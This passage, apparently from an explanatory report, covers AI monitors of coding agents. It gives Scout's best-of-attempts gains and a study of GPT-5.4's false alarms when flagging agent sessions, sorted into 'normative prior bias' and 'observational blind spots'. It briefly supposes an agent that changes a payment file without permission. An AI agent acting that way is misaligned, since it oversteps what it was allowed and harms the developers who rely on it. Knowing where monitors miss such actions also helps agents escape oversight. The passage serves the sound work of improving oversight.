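Scout could also choose among several attempts at the same task. Picking the attempt it rated highest raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. This could help a supervisor who can run an agent several times. The experiment didn't test whether Scout's warnings help people find errors in a single run.

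### Two kinds of false alarm in the log study

Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions also shows how easily a capable model can flag problems that aren't there. On its first pass, GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 episodes, although it was instructed to quote evidence and prefer accuracy over completeness. A second pass by the same model kept 16,118 (53.9%). The researchers inspected 100 records from the first pass and identified two recurring kinds of false alarm.

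They call the first kind "normative prior bias", in which the model flagged behaviour it considered improper although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. For example, the model might flag an agent for adding a test that nobody requested, when the developer might be happy to have it. This kind accounted for 42.28% of the rejected episodes.

The other 57.72% were "observational blind spots", in which the model flagged the agent without enough information about what had happened. Most often, it flagged the agent for not doing something that the agent may have done outside the recorded chat, such as editing a file. In other cases, the session had ended before the agent could finish, or the judgement depended on facts about the project that the chat didn't contain.

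The second pass rejected many more false alarms when its instructions described them. When the researchers removed those descriptions in a test, the share of episodes it kept rose from 56% to 74%, and 27 of the 30 newly accepted episodes they reviewed were false alarms. A team that uses a model to monitor its agents could similarly collect the monitor's mistakes and describe them in its instructions.

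The 53.9% isn't an estimate of how often a live monitor would be right. A monitor with access to every file change and command would avoid many of the blind spots. The other kind of false alarm is harder to interpret because the study counted a problem only if the developer objected. If an agent changes a payment file without permission and the developer doesn't notice, the second pass should reject the episode, but a supervisor would want the warning. To catch what people miss, a live monitor has to compare the agent's actions with the request instead of waiting for an objection, and it has to tolerate more false alarms.
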